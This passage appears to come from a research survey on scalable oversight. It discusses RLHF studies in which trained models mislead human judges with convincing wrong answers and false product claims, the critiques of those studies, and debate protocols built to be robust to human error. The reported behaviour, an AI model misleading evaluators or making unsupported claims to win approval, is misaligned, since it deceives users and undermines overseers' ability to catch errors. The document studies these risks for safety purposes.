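Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there does not come from a change in which problems it failed. The judges did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, against 540 before).

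If judges approve 70.2% of the trained model's wrong answers on average, they must be wrong more often than right on some of them, which means those answers have a flip rate above 1/2. At least 40% of the wrong answers must be of this kind, because with a smaller share the average would be below 70.2% even if judges always approved these answers and approved the others half the time. Sampling error aside, the judges' labels on the trained model's output therefore violate both the Massart and the Tsybakov condition. The averages before training are below 1/2, so they don't demonstrate a violation.

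Wen and colleagues also described how the outputs misled people. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Its wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test a judge wrote. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

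It is less certain whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. The model being trained received only a shortened version, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have detected it if the model had.

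Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the full passages and switching to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or the training with the other two rewards. The programming task had related problems, such as descriptions cut short in roughly 30% of cases, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

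In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defended omitting the passages as a way to simulate people who have no time to check long texts. But the judges in their experiment did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to simulate. The experiment is still good evidence that training can produce answers that most judges misjudge, but weaker evidence that this will happen when the language model could earn the same reward by answering correctly.

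Judges may also lack the relevant information in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which an assistant knows the products' features but the customer sees only the prices. In its 3,600 scenarios, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. Training a version of Llama-3-8B for customer satisfaction had the following effect.

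| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained model's responses, 48% more than before training. The table measures the assistant's false or unsupported claims, as classified by a language model, not the error rate of human judges. Estimates of the model's beliefs about the products suggest that they had not become much less accurate, but that its claims reflected them less closely.

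Telling judges how things turned out before they rate can prevent such errors. *RLHS* (2025), the earlier work that supplied the trained models, had judges rate the assistant's advice after seeing the simulated consequences of following it. Compared with training on immediate ratings, training on these hindsight ratings produced lower immediate satisfaction but left users better off. The method helps only where the consequences appear soon enough or a simulation can predict them.

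### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. They argue that optimizing for human approval concentrates a system's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the system does not intend to deceive.

A concentration of this kind does not always increase the number of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a set of reports contains 90 obvious and 10 subtle errors, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss about 12 of the 100 errors. If training removes all but 5 of the obvious errors, they miss about 8 of the remaining 15. The share they miss has risen from 12.5% to 55%, but the number has fallen. If training also triples the subtle errors to 30, reviewers miss about 24, about twice as many as at the start.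 The results of Wen and colleagues look more like the second case, because approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect subtle errors in research done by AI systems. The systems may make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested. They also produce more work than people can review carefully, and copies of one model tend to share the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors of current models are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim about harder tasks is a prediction, and testing it requires tasks whose correct answers the researchers know but the reviewers find hard to judge.

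### Modeling what annotators know

If developers knew which flaws annotators overlook, they could account for this when fitting the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, presented at a workshop in 2024, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's answer is likely to match their true preferences. In a test with unreliable annotators, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

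The form of the adjustment matters. Multiplying the whole reward gap by a reliability k > 0 would act like the temperature discussed earlier and leave the majority right on every pair. Applying k only to accuracy allows for a shared mistake:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(style gap + k · accuracy gap).

If A scores 2 higher than B in accuracy and 1 lower in style, its true reward is higher by 1. With k = 0.2, annotators perceive a gap of −0.6, and 65% of them choose B. Ordinary training would reproduce that preference. If k is known, training can instead restore the accuracy gap to its full size and rank A first.

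k cannot be estimated from the votes, because annotators who fail to notice errors vote the same way as annotators who don't care about them. It has to be measured separately, for example with tests that have known answers. The true k may also fall during training if the model learns to make errors that are harder to notice, and a correction based on the old value is then too weak.

### An unknown fraction of wrong answers

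Another approach accepts that some human answers will be wrong and tries to reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on them. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim before a human judge. The systems break the claim into smaller ones until they reach questions that the judge can answer directly. In its 2025 outline of a safety argument based on debate, the UK AI Security Institute lists sufficiently reliable human input as an assumption.

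*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaced this with the weaker assumption that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Unlike Massart noise, this allows a flip rate of 100% on the affected questions. It resembles adversarial corruption, except that ε limits the fraction of questions affected instead of the fraction of collected labels.

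In Irving's debate protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and he can overwrite the human's answer whenever a marked question comes up in the debate. If Alice's case for a false claim depends on the human answering some questions wrongly, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. If the claim is true, Alice needs an argument that holds whatever Bob overwrites. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

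For example, suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε = 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on one answer by overwriting it. But if the argument needs only a majority of 301 answers, all of which favor Alice, it survives because Bob would have to overturn 151 of them.

Bob can't write out a list of marked questions if there are too many, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the main question is known. Cliff decides for each question whether to reject the human's answer, starting from the saved state each time so that earlier questions don't influence the decision. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance, and Irving had no solution to this. The protocol's guarantees are also unclear when the debaters have limited computing power.

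### Which questions count

The meaning of ε depends on the distribution μ. Irving considers two candidates for μ, the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive and the distribution that trained debaters induce by choosing which questions reach the human. A low error rate on natural questions does not make debate reliable, because the debaters may concentrate on unusual questions that all fall within the 1% that people get wrong. The opening example describes the same problem in reward training.

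With the induced distribution, the limit applies to the questions that arise in practice, which developers can observe in the trained debaters' behavior. But the claim that people are right on all but a fraction ε of these questions is then much harder to defend, since training may have selected the questions because people get them wrong.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the relevant questions have no known answers. Irving replied that, if μ is known, developers can sometimes check against more careful answers, such as those from teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing". Checking against more careful answers detects only errors that additional effort removes, so it would miss any that the experts share. Adjusting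 ε finds the largest value at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be below the human error rate.

Wei Dai also doubted that useful arguments would survive Bob's overwriting. Suppose an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop replaces the human, and μ is uniform over all programs. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Similarly, in the example of 301 answers, if μ covers 10 million questions instead of 10,000, Bob can overwrite 100,000 answers, including every one that Alice uses. A broad natural distribution therefore makes the assumption about human errors easier to believe but leaves Alice with fewer arguments that can win. Irving's reply addressed only how to measure ε.

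Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the causes of human error matter too. Tiredness mostly produces random mistakes, while manipulation can produce predictable ones. If a debater's arguments can manipulate the judge, ε depends on the debater as well as the judge and could rise during training.

### Arguments with a margin for error

Later work measures robustness within a single argument, so it doesn't have to give Bob a budget based on all possible questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers they use are wrong. A single AI system can then prove the result to a verifier who checks only some of the answers. In one version, the number of checks is of order 1/ε, however many answers the computation uses. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing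 questions or taking the majority answer of several people, although a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of those people make.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate protocol in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. In the paper's example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of 99 published papers correctly support it. If she counts 66 supporting papers but the majority do not actually support it, at least 17 of her 66 entries must be false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by checking an entry at random. If she counts only 50, a single false entry could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The protocol rules out the second kind of argument.

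When every claim has such a margin, Bob's search stays manageable even if the debate has several levels of subclaims. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, an exhaustive check covers about 970,000 final claims, while the protocol needs on the order of 4³ = 64 repetitions, apart from a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgment is through answers to questions.

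This margin also protects against scattered mistakes by the judge. With 66 papers correctly counted in favor, the judge would have to wrongly reject 17 of them to overturn the conclusion. But if 20 of those papers use a method that the judge wrongly considers invalid, that single misconception is enough to overturn it. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. It lists as an open problem whether a debater could block questions that exploit these biases in *prover–estimator debate*, where one system proposes subclaims and the other estimates their probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced that protocol, also left systematic human error to future work.
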